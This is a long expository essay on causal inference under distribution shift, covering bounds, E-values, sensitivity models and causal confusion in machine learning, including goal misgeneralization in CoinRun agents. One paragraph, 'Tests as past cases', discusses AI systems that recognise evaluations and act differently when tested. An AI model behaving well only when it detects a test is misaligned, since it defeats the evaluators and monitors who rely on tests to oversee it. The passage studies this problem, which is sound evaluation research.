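They tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment. The models predicted rentals from temperature, feeling temperature, humidity and wind. Invariant causal prediction found no usable set of features in any of the five rounds, so it predicted a constant, with a mean squared error of 47.4. Ordinary regression on all four features had an error of 35.1, and the adaptive method had an error of 33.8. A *contextual* model, in which the weight on every feature could vary with the day's summary, had the lowest error, at 30.4.

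That result favours Reddy and colleagues' advice to learn relations specific to each environment, but in a second test, predicting income across American states and Puerto Rico, the two adaptive approaches were only slightly better than ordinary regression. When a simpler, fixed summary replaced the learned one, the contextual model's average error nearly doubled, mainly because of Alaska. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, and the model's error there was 24.1, compared with 0.9 for the adaptive method and 0.8 for ordinary regression. Letting every weight vary seems sensible only when there are many training environments and their range includes the target.

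No rule of either kind can succeed if two different shifts leave the same traces in the features. Zuo and Wang prove this with their example. Suppose that either C₁ or the noise in X becomes more variable, with its variance rising by 8. X becomes more variable by the same amount in both cases, and the joint distribution of C₂ and X is identical. For the predictors above, the errors are:

| | Using C₂ alone | Using C₂ and X |
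|---|---|---|
| C₁ varies more | 10 | 3.5 |
| The noise in X varies more | 2 | 3.5 |

A method should keep the proxy under the first shift and drop it under the second, but if it uses only the features, it must make the same choice in both. Similarly, if 16% of the new clinic's patients have walking frames, the patients could be healthier or the clinic could be handing out fewer frames. To tell which, the doctors would need to know how the clinic hands out frames or see how some of its patients fare.

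## Limits on the error when nothing more can be measured

If the new clinic's doctors can't find out what their count of walking frames means, they can still work out the range of answers that fit their data. Without assumptions, this range is very wide. Assumptions narrow it, but the narrower range is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind it.

### The range without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski published the basic calculation in 1990. Take 100 patients from the old clinic's file:

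| | Recovered | Didn't recover |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 37 | 13 |
| Without the drug | 21 | 29 |

Compare giving the drug to everybody with giving it to nobody. The drug could do harm only to the 13 who took it and didn't recover, who might have recovered without it, and to the 21 who recovered without it, who might not have recovered with it. So it costs at most 34 recoveries. By the same reasoning it could help only the other 37 + 29 = 66. The effect therefore lies between −34 and +66 points. In general,

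−[P(drug, no recovery) + P(no drug, recovery)] ≤ effect ≤ P(drug, recovery) + P(no drug, no recovery).

Every patient belongs to exactly one cell of the table, so for a yes-or-no outcome the range is always 100 points wide. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that it also always contains zero. This is because any file is compatible with a drug that changes nobody's outcome. Adding patients or splitting them by recorded features doesn't narrow the range. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) gives formulas for a separate range for each combination of features, and each is also 100 points wide. Still, the file halves the range, since without it the effect could be anything from −100 to +100.

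The new clinic's own records happen to give the same range, −34 to +66, although the effect there is −7 rather than +5. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) raises a related concern about reporting only the bounds, which is that two datasets can have the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence that the treatment helps some people.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes assumptions that narrow the range. If the drug never harms anyone, the effect lies between 0 and +66. If the doctors always chose the better option for each patient, the 42 patients who didn't recover wouldn't have recovered with the other option either. The drug could then harm only the 21 who recovered without it and help only the 37 who recovered with it, so the range is −21 to +37. Both assumptions are false here, because the drug harms robust patients and the doctors tend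 to give it to them, so the ranges contain the true effect of +5 only by luck. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, so that readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

### From smoking to the E-value

Another approach is to ask how strong a hidden factor must be to produce the whole association. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that lung cancer was about nine times as common among smokers, even after they adjusted for many recorded factors. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1957 that a hidden gene might cause both smoking and cancer.

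Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher in 1959. If smoking were harmless and only people with the gene got lung cancer, the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain why smokers got the disease nine times as often. If 45% of smokers carried it, for example, at most 5% of non-smokers could. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. Nobody knew of such a gene, and Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the argument with putting an end to Fisher's hypothesis.

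Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later combined the two conditions. Let A be how many times as common the hidden factor is among treated people as among untreated ones, and B how many times it multiplies the chance of the outcome. If the treatment does nothing, then

observed risk ratio ≤ A × B / (A + B − 1).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced this to one number, the *E-value*. Setting A equal to B and solving gives

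E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed risk ratio. In an American study from 1958, 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers had lung cancer. The risk ratio is 10.73, so the E-value is 20.95.

In the old clinic's file the risk ratio is 74 / 42 = 1.76, and the E-value is 2.92. A hidden factor that is 2.92 times as common among treated patients and multiplies the chance of recovery by 2.92 could be just strong enough to explain the whole association. A factor can be weaker in one respect if it is stronger in the other, so one that is only twice as common among treated patients would have to multiply the chance of recovery by 7.4. But a factor below 1.76 in either respect can't explain the whole association.

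Robustness is strong enough to make a drug that does nothing look effective. Robustness is four times as common among treated patients (80% versus 20%), and without the drug it triples the chance of recovery (90% versus 30%). With A = 4 and B = 3, the formula allows a risk ratio of up to 2 for such a drug.

### Is the E-value informative?

Critics point out that the E-value only restates the risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders. It also depends on how an analyst states the result. The old file's *odds ratio* is 3.93, which would give an E-value of 7.3 if put directly into the formula. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first when the outcome is common, which lowers the E-value to 3.4.

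A more serious dispute is about how to interpret large and small E-values. John Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a large E-value may offer little reassurance, because dozens of weak hidden confounders could add up to a strong one. Sander Greenland argued that a small E-value may be too discouraging, because recorded factors such as age often account for much of the hidden factors' effect. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) shows that both arguments can be right.

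One study used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine whether a group of painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. After adjustment for 14 recorded factors, the risk ratio was 1.15. The study then treated those 14 as the only confounders and recalculated the ratio without adjusting for any of them. This gave 1.24, a bias of 7%, with an E-value of 1.79. But the hidden factors' true strengths, as defined for the E-value, were 9.93 and 261, because the definitions use the most extreme combinations of all 14. Someone who knew those strengths could conclude only that the true ratio was at least 0.13, which would make a nearly correct estimate look worthless.

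VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) reject fixed cut-offs in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, an earlier reply to critics. They want researchers to name the confounders they suspect, compare the E-value with the strength of recorded factors, and also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. They say that data lacking three or four important known confounders probably can't give a reasonable estimate. The Swedish example doesn't fit this claim well, since the estimate was close with 14 missing, although nobody could have known this from the incomplete records. Their better argument is that many researchers who don't use E-values do nothing about unmeasured confounding. In a sample of 69 comparable papers without E-values, 52 didn't discuss it at all.

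Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, asks how often an association that people took seriously has turned out to be entirely due to unsuspected confounders. Hormone therapy is close to an example, though researchers did suspect some of the confounders. The pooled risk ratio of 0.66 for the combined therapy corresponds to an E-value of 2.4, yet the trial's estimate was in the opposite direction. Part of that error may have come from selection, which the E-value doesn't cover. The E-value seems useful for dismissing weak confounders, but not as a score for how far to trust a study.

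### Limiting how much a hidden factor affects treatment

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, gives a range for the effect itself. An analyst picks a number Λ (lambda), which is at least 1, and assumes that for every patient

1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment given the recorded features and the hidden factor) / (odds of treatment given the recorded features alone) ≤ Λ.

Setting Λ to 1 rules out hidden confounding, and larger values allow more of it. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) notes that, within the limits set by Λ, the model requires no assumption about how the chance of treatment depends on the hidden factor.

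Half of the old clinic's patients get the drug. If Λ is 2, each patient's chance of getting it lies between a third and two thirds, and no kind of patient can be more than twice as common among the untreated as among the treated, or the reverse. The lowest possible effect then follows in three steps:

1. With the drug, 26% of treated patients failed to recover. At most 52% of the untreated would have failed with it, so at least 24 of those 50 would have recovered. With the 37 who did, that makes at least 61 recoveries if everybody takes the drug.
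2. Without the drug, 58% of untreated patients failed to recover. At least 29% of the treated would have failed without it, so at most 35.5 of those 50 would have recovered. With the 21 who did, that makes at most 56.5 recoveries if nobody takes it.
3. The effect is therefore at least 61 − 56.5 = +4.5 points.

The same steps give the other ranges:

| Λ | Chance of getting the drug | Range for the effect |
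|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% for everyone | +32 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | +15.8 to +43.3 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | +4.5 to +49 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | −12 to +54.7 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −17.5 to +57.5 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −34 to +66 |

For frailty, the right value of Λ is 4. The range of possible effects includes zero once Λ exceeds about 2.2, so the sign of the effect remains uncertain.

The analyst has to choose Λ, because the records can't reveal it. One way is to pretend that a recorded feature is hidden and see how much it affects treatment. Ding finds this intuitive but knows of no formal justification for it. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* favours limits on quantities that experts can judge from their knowledge of the subject. I think the most practical choice is to report the value at which the conclusion fails. The old clinic's doctors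 could then consider whether anything unrecorded changes the odds that they prescribe the drug by more than a factor of two, and they would probably think of frailty.

Values of Λ are not comparable across models. Paul Rosenbaum's older model limits the odds ratio between any two patients with the same recorded features. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows that a limit of Λ in Tan's model can correspond to Λ² in Rosenbaum's. At the old clinic, the limit is 4 in Tan's model and 16 in Rosenbaum's. Some critics find both models too pessimistic because a few unusual patients can determine the limit. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average influence of the hidden factor instead.

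### Limiting how far the target may differ

In *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023), Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel extend Tan's model to treatments that vary in dose or change over time. They also interpret hidden confounding as a distribution shift from the people who got the treatment to the whole population.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* puts a limit on the shift between the training data and the target. The developer chooses a distance ρ and looks for the formula f that minimises

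the largest mean error of f under any distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution.

Suppose 42% of untreated patients recover at the old clinic, and a developer predicting recovery elsewhere allows the rate to be up to 5 points higher or lower. The prediction with the smallest worst-case mean squared error is then 47%. If the developer allows 30 points, it is 50%, which has a mean squared error of 0.25 whatever the true rate is. At the new clinic, where the true rate is 72%, predicting 50% is better than predicting 42% (0.29) but worse than predicting 72% (0.20). A developer who allows for large shifts therefore gets safe predictions that carry very little information.

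As with Λ, the training data don't determine ρ. Differences among past environments give some guidance for choosing it, if the next environment is likely to differ by a similar amount. Results on real tabular data have been disappointing, as the earlier comparison of 60,000 configurations showed. One likely reason is that the distance measure treats all shifts of the same size alike, so the method guards against many that would never happen.

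### Prediction intervals and bounds for an unseen clinic

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a single forecast. Suppose a formula predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The developer holds back 99 past patients, calculates the error for each, and finds that the 90th smallest error is 4 days. If the new patient is exchangeable with those 99, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. The interval "prediction ± 4 days" therefore contains the true stay at least 90% of the time, however bad the formula is.

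A shift breaks this guarantee, but a limit on its size restores part of it. If no kind of patient is more than Λ times as common in the target as among the 99, misses can be at most Λ times as common too. Robust patients are 1.8 times as common at the new clinic as at the old one, so a 90% interval could miss up to 18% of the time there. Using the 95th smallest error instead would keep misses below 10%. The same reasoning applies to hidden confounding, where the developer has to use errors from treated patients to predict how untreated patients would do on the drug. Frail patients are four times as common among the untreated as among the treated, so the 90% interval could miss up to 40% of the time.

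Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across patients. At the old clinic, all of the misses could fall on the frail half, and the interval would then miss 20% of frail patients.

When people know which parts of a causal system differ between places but can't measure them, they can calculate bounds for the new place, an approach called *partial transportability*. For example, a rule that predicts recovery for patients on the drug and no recovery for the rest is wrong for 13 + 21 = 34% of the old clinic's patients. If all of those errors are for frail patients, the rule is wrong for 68% of the frail and none of the robust, and its error rate at the new clinic is 7%. If they are all for robust patients, its error rate there is 61%. So someone who knows the mix of patients at both clinics, but not who is frail, can say only that the new clinic's error rate is between 7% and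 61%.

The same method gives bounds on the drug's effect at the new clinic from the old clinic's perfect trial. The 65% recovery rate with the drug could mean that 30% of robust and 100% of frail patients recovered, or the reverse, so the rate at the new clinic lies between 37% and 93%. Without the drug, it lies between 28% and 92%. The effect there could be anything from −55 to +65 points, a wider range than the new clinic's own records give with no assumptions. If robust patients recover at least as often as frail ones, both with and without the drug, the range narrows to −27 to +33.

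### What a few outcomes from the target add

A small number of target outcomes can make some of these assumptions unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues designed their method for roughly 10 to 100 target outcomes. Retraining the small network on 32 target cases raised the share of state pairs that their method won, among pairs with a clear winner, from 85% to 86% for income, from 78% to 86% for moving house and from 45% to 56% for public health insurance.

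Retraining helped most where the outcome rates had changed most. For public health insurance, it improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points across the 500 worst pairs of states. Adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia raised the score by a further 1.4 points on average. With 64 target cases, training on 32 and choosing settings with the other 32 worked better for moving house and health insurance than using all 64 to choose settings. These are useful gains from little data, but Zeng and colleagues claim only to correct small shifts.

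With outcomes from 32 patients, the new clinic could estimate its overall recovery rate to within about 15 points, which would often be enough to show that the old forecast of 58% is too low. Ordinary outcomes like these improve forecasts under current practice, but they don't remove confounding. Recovery at the new clinic is about 8 points more common among patients who take the drug than among those who don't, even though the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 7 points.

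A randomised trial at the new clinic would measure the effect itself, but it needs many more patients. With 32 patients, 16 in each group, the margin of error is about ±27 points. The trial would need about 340 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out the old clinic's +5, and about 1,000 to have the same chance of showing that the drug does harm. A trial can still be more useful than records that give a smaller margin of error. Ding reanalyses a well-known trial in which a job-training programme raised yearly earnings by $1,794, with a standard error of $671. In an observational version of the data with 16,177 people, the simple comparison gives a loss of $8,506, with a standard error of $583. Two regressions that adjust for recorded features give +$1,068 and −$4,266, and matching similar people gives +$1,748. The matching estimate is very close to the trial's, but without the trial an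 analyst would have had much less reason to prefer it.

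## Causal confusion: whether more training examples remove the problem

A proxy, a label for each environment or a trial at the new clinic would add information that the old file lacks. Developers of large AI models have instead relied heavily on adding more cases. Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling paradigm*, argue that misleading links may not cancel out even in the vast amount of text a language model learns from. *Causal confusion* means relying on a feature that was correlated with the outcome in training but doesn't cause it.

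### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream whenever the sun shines. A model with data on clothes and purchases but not the weather may treat the shorts as the cause of the purchases.

With some illustrative numbers, suppose that 90% of people in shorts want ice cream when it is sunny and 10% when it isn't. (Kirk and Krueger use 90% and 25%, but 10% gives rounder results.) In a sunny town, 75% of the people in shorts are out on a sunny day, and in a cloudy town 25% are. The share of people in shorts who want ice cream is then

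- sunny town: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%
- cloudy town: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

A model trained on equal numbers of cases from both towns, given only the shorts as input, predicts 50%. This is 20 percentage points too low in one town and 20 too high in the other. A billion more cases in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 50%. Butler and colleagues point out that medical models can likewise fail at a new hospital, no matter how much data they were trained on.

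The error matters more when somebody acts on the model's predictions. Imagine a third town where half the days are sunny. People there wear shorts on 75% of sunny days and 25% of other days, and shorts make no difference to whether they want ice cream. In that town, 70% of people in shorts want ice cream and 30% of everyone else. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly accurate, but an ice-cream seller who relies on it and hands out free shorts will gain no customers. Kirk and Krueger suspect that the true effect of shorts on wanting ice cream may be slightly negative, since shorts keep people cool.

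### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for large models runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train these models on fixed data by making the average error as small as possible.
2. The data leave out some factors that affect the outcomes, so no model can predict them perfectly.
3. Features that stand in for the missing factors reduce the error, so training produces a model that relies on them, whatever its size.
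4. More data don't change this unless the missing factors are as common in training as in the target cases, or the data show which environment each case came from.
5. People will use these models to act in unfamiliar situations, and the models' own actions will create some of those situations.
6. The models will therefore make mistakes in use that a larger scale doesn't prevent.

Kirk and Krueger think causal confusion is likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. They offered little direct evidence. DALL-E 2, an early image generator, tended to draw red stop signs when asked for a green one in a field of red flowers, possibly because nearly all the stop signs in its training images were red. A reader of their post suggested instead that the component that matched pictures with captions had rarely been trained to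 distinguish such similar captions, so a small change in its training would probably fix the fault. If so, the model needed different examples rather than more of the same kind.

### When the context reveals the hidden factor

The assumption that the data leave out the hidden factor is weaker for a model that reads many cases at once. Suppose each training document lists people from one town, asked on different days. If seven of the first ten people in shorts wanted ice cream, the odds that the document comes from the sunny town are (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The chance that the next person in shorts wants ice cream is then about 69%. Training rewards a model for predicting this even though nobody has labelled the towns.

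Kirk and Krueger claim that training to minimize average error can never avoid causal confusion without such labels. For forecasts, this is true only if the context contains no clues to the environment. A reader objected that a deep network could discover the missing variable, and they replied that fixed training data can't establish which of a model's guesses about hidden variables is right. But a forecaster often doesn't need to identify the hidden variable. The ten earlier people indicate the town's rate whether the underlying cause is sunshine or a school holiday.

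Their answer works much better for actions. Data on a thousand more people from the third town would confirm the rates of 70% and 30%, but would not show the effect of handing out shorts. Context also helps only if the training data include enough different places. In a desert town the rate might be nearly 90%, but a model trained only on the sunny and cloudy towns has no basis for predicting more than 70%.

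### Text that describes causes and experiments

Besides lists of purchases, language models learn from statements that hot weather makes people want ice cream, explanations of why correlation isn't causation, and reports of randomised trials. A fixed dataset can therefore include results from interventions that other people carried out.

In the discussion under the post, the authors accepted that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, which would take some causal reasoning. They found it plausible that a reasonable amount of scaling would make this reasoning robust, and that it would govern how a model reasons internally, but they doubted both, especially the second. They also suggested drawing out what a model has read about causes and using it to correct the model, an idea they considered promising but speculative.

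*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system can learn to experiment just by imitating someone else's experiments. Each task had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The agent could first set each variable in turn and observe how the others changed. It then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

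The agent learned from recordings of an expert program that ran these experiments and then chose the best action. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on a path through D. The agent still earned nearly the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple rules or correlation-based strategies. In a harder version with ten variables, the agent received a cue showing which five mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

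This shows that learning from fixed data can teach more than correlations. But the agent had to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough. It also had a complete view of a small system and a teacher that always experimented properly, whereas ordinary text mixes good experiments with much poor reasoning about causes.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion adjustable weights trained only to predict the next word. It could apply an experimentation strategy to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations and reasoning. Explanations even helped other agents choose the right feature when the training data couldn't distinguish it from a misleading one, because explanations include which feature matters and the outcomes alone don't.

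### Whether compression favours the true causes

Another objection is that large models have to compress their data, and representing true causes is a compact way to do it. Twenty summer habits, such as wearing shorts and buying ice cream, have 190 pairwise links. A model that represents the weather needs only 20 links, one from the weather to each habit. As a model compresses more text about summer, a rule that shorts lead to ice cream should become unnecessary.

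Kirk and Krueger considered a similar view, that a good causal model might eventually be the simplest way to explain the data. They called it speculative but didn't dismiss it. The experiments with coloured digits give it mixed support, since more data made networks rely more on the digit's shape in some cases and more on a misleading watermark in others.

A good forecaster should keep using shorts to predict ice cream sales even after learning that the weather drives both. Someone indoors who sees a passer-by in shorts can reasonably infer that it is sunny and that ice cream will sell. The danger is that a model also uses this link to predict whether handing out shorts would increase sales, and the amount of compression doesn't determine whether it will make this mistake.

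### Correcting a model while people use it

Developers usually train a language model further after its main training, and they could keep doing so with data from its use. Kirk and Krueger say the most important and most uncertain part of their argument is whether this further training can correct what a model has already learned. They worry that more training of the same kind would replace old misleading links with new ones. It might also come too late if the model's own actions change its environment quickly.

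At the new clinic, for example, retraining a model on ordinary records would correct its forecasts, but the harmful drug would still appear to help. If the system chose treatments at random and learned from the results, it would discover that the drug does harm. So corrections made during deployment can remove the confusion, but only if the system's actions, or someone else's, amount to an experiment.

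Further training can also introduce confusion. Developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons of outputs or actions and then scores new ones. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models remained causally confused even with many comparisons. When a robot feeds a person, for example, all the good attempts push the spoon towards the mouth with some force, so a reward model can learn that more force is better. Kirk and Krueger attribute the study's results to limited data and the lack of earlier training, and they advise against applying them to other settings. Their caution seems right for large language models, although the feeding example shows why comparisons among good attempts can leave out the cases that matter.

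### What an agent must know to adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it adapts well to distribution shifts. They measure adaptation by the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible one. The shifts are interventions on factors in the environment, including factors hidden from the agent, and the agent receives a description of each shift.

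Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any such shift or any random mixture of them, then in almost all environments an observer could work out from its choices the causal graph and the probabilities of all the factors that affect the result. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate causal model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. The observer must know how the result depends on the agent's choice and on the other factors that directly affect it.

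The new clinic gives a simple version of the proof. An agent there has to choose between giving the drug to everyone and giving it to no one, and it can't see who is frail. The drug is the better choice if fewer than two thirds of patients are robust. Imagine an intervention that makes each patient frail with probability p, and tell the agent what p is. The share of robust patients falls from 90% to

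0.9 × (1 − p),

so a perfect agent switches to the drug when p passes 26%. Someone who sees only where it switches can calculate (2/3) / (1 − 0.26), which gives the original 90%. An agent that switches at 20% acts as if the share had been 83%. This mistake costs it at most 1.6 points of recovery, so a small regret means a fairly small error in the model.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. The old clinic's file fits both a drug that helps everyone and one that harms everyone, so training on that file alone can't guarantee an agent low regret under every shift. Here the theorem supports Kirk and Krueger.

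The proof also assumes extreme robustness, since the agent must handle interventions on every relevant factor. A system could handle all the shifts it actually meets while knowing much less. And "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, whatever goes on inside it. The proof covers tasks such as prediction and classification, where the agent's decision doesn't alter the factors that determine the result, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further.

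Butler and colleagues cite the theorem as one inspiration for their 2026 proposal to design medical models around causal graphs. The theorem supports the proposal only indirectly, because it applies regardless of how an agent was trained. A developer might get the same robustness without drawing a graph.

Richens and Everitt report that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is some evidence that prediction alone can teach a network about the process behind its data. But the list of moves completely determines the position, so the network never had to deal with a missing factor. Neither this work nor the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues shows that a model trained on ordinary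 text will predict the effects of actions well when a factor is missing.

### A car that brakes when its brake light is on

Sometimes the training data contain the right feature, but a misleading one fits almost equally well. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive by copying an expert, using camera images that show both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

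The ordinary test, which measures accuracy on held-back recordings, misses the problem. Suppose that in every 200 video frames the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A rule that brakes only when the light is on is wrong in just the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is 99% accurate on the recordings. On the road, a network that learned this rule would never brake, because the light can't come on until the network brakes.

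*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the hidden confounder, since it causes both the braking and the brake light. But the hazard needn't be hidden, because a pedestrian in the road can be visible in the camera image. The network then has the information it needs but relies on the brake light, which is an easier cue.

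The same thing happened in a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues report from an earlier team. Two identical networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, one with a record of the car's recent path and one without:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
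| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network given more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far. The collision figures vary too much to be strong evidence on their own.

De Haan and colleagues mainly showed that extra *inputs* can make such systems worse, though *Causal Machine Learning* says that more data can. In several simple games and control tasks, networks that were also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did. Extra demonstrations therefore sometimes helped. Readers of a blog post by Player2 credit the company with showing that deeper networks and more data reduce causal confusion, though one of them asks how it measured this. The claim is weak evidence until others can check the measure, because the company is describing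 its own system.

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy uses experiments. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ask the expert what to do in the situations where these versions of the network disagree most, or let the versions act and keep the inputs that lead to high rewards. A version that ignores the brake light would soon stand out. This way of asking the expert took far fewer questions than a standard method that also relies on expert advice.

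A language model trained on human text can make a similar mistake by treating its own output as evidence about the world, a problem Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed in 2021. Suppose a model has learned from the old clinic's records to write both prescriptions and outcomes. Doctors there prescribe the drug mostly to robust patients, and 74% of the patients they give it to recover. The model has no information about who is frail, so its own prescriptions are not evidence that a patient is robust, and the right forecast is 65%. If it treats its prescription as a doctor's, it will still predict 74%. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's past outputs as interventions, but Kirk and Krueger point out that they give no way to train a model to do this from fixed data alone.

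### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in agents that learn from rewards instead of copying an expert. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so its abilities carried over to the new levels even though its goal didn't.

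The agent sometimes touches the coin on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come only from being better at staying alive.

A few counterexamples made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. Those trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and they kept relying on location until the cheese had varied over quite a large region in training.

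Counterexamples work here because the coin is visible, but in the shorts and ice cream example the weather isn't in the data, so no single case can show the model what to use instead of shorts. If 2% of the training cases come from the cloudy town and the rest from the sunny one, the model's prediction for people in shorts falls only from 70% to 69.2%, while the correct figure for the cloudy town is 30%.

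A developer can also make better use of a few informative exceptions already in a large dataset. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed recordings in which a misleading feature nearly always accompanied the right action. Longer training consistently reduced the confusion, probably because the rare exceptions came to account for most of the remaining error once the agent had mastered the common cases. Choosing training cases on which several copies of the network disagreed reduced the confusion significantly faster. The tasks were small simulations that the team had built to contain both the misleading feature and the exceptions.

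### Tests as past cases

Developers use tests as past cases to predict how an AI system will behave in later use. If the system can tell a test from ordinary use, its behaviour may depend on the difference. "Behaves well" and "behaves well during tests" then fit every test that the system recognises, just as "green" and "grue" fit every emerald examined so far. Adding more such tests can't separate the two rules, and neither can holding some of them back. To separate them, developers need to check what the system does in cases it takes for ordinary use. They can make tests more realistic or monitor the system in real use, but they also need some evidence that it hasn't noticed the checking. A system that recognises tests may still behave the same way outside them, but its good results in those tests aren't much evidence that it will.

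## How well language models predict experiments and events they have not seen

A language model that gives the correct result of an old experiment may have predicted it or learned it from its training text. Developers train these models on so much text that any published result could be included. If the result was included, the experiment is a past case for the model, even if the person running the test thinks of it as a target case.

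The obvious precaution is to test the model on results that first became public after its training data end. The date on a journal article doesn't show when its results became public, particularly in economics, where papers often circulate for years before a journal publishes them.

Answers to questions about world events can also leak through web search, which models usually use while forecasting. A search about last year's election, for example, turns up the winner. ForecastBench and the forecasting website Metaculus avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. But researchers then have to wait for the answers, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions, because the web keeps changing. The alternative is *pastcasting*, in which researchers save a large collection of web pages when a question is written, and a model later makes its forecast using only those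 pages.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a test that uses a frozen archive and questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge that nobody had in October. So a frozen archive works only for models whose training data end before the questions begin.

### Survey experiments

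In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen participants different texts and compare their answers. A study in *Nature* in July 2026, by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 such experiments. All used nationally representative American samples, and together they measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. According to taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch*, GPT-4 received each study's design, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants that included age, education and political party. It then answered as each participant. The predicted effect was the difference between its average answers to two texts.

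GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, which is good evidence that it was not just repeating results from that data.

However, GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters also overestimated them, taz reports. As in the database studies of drugs, predictions can correlate highly with the real results even when they all share an error.

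Halving every prediction would correct the error in these experiments. But the factor of two comes from past experiments, so applying it to a new kind of study is another extrapolation, like cutting the early Opower estimates by a quarter. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and people make partly different mistakes.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 *megastudies*, which each compare many interventions at once. The correlation was lower there, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasters. A lower correlation needn't mean larger errors. If a model's errors are unrelated to the true effects,

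correlation = s / √(s² + e²),

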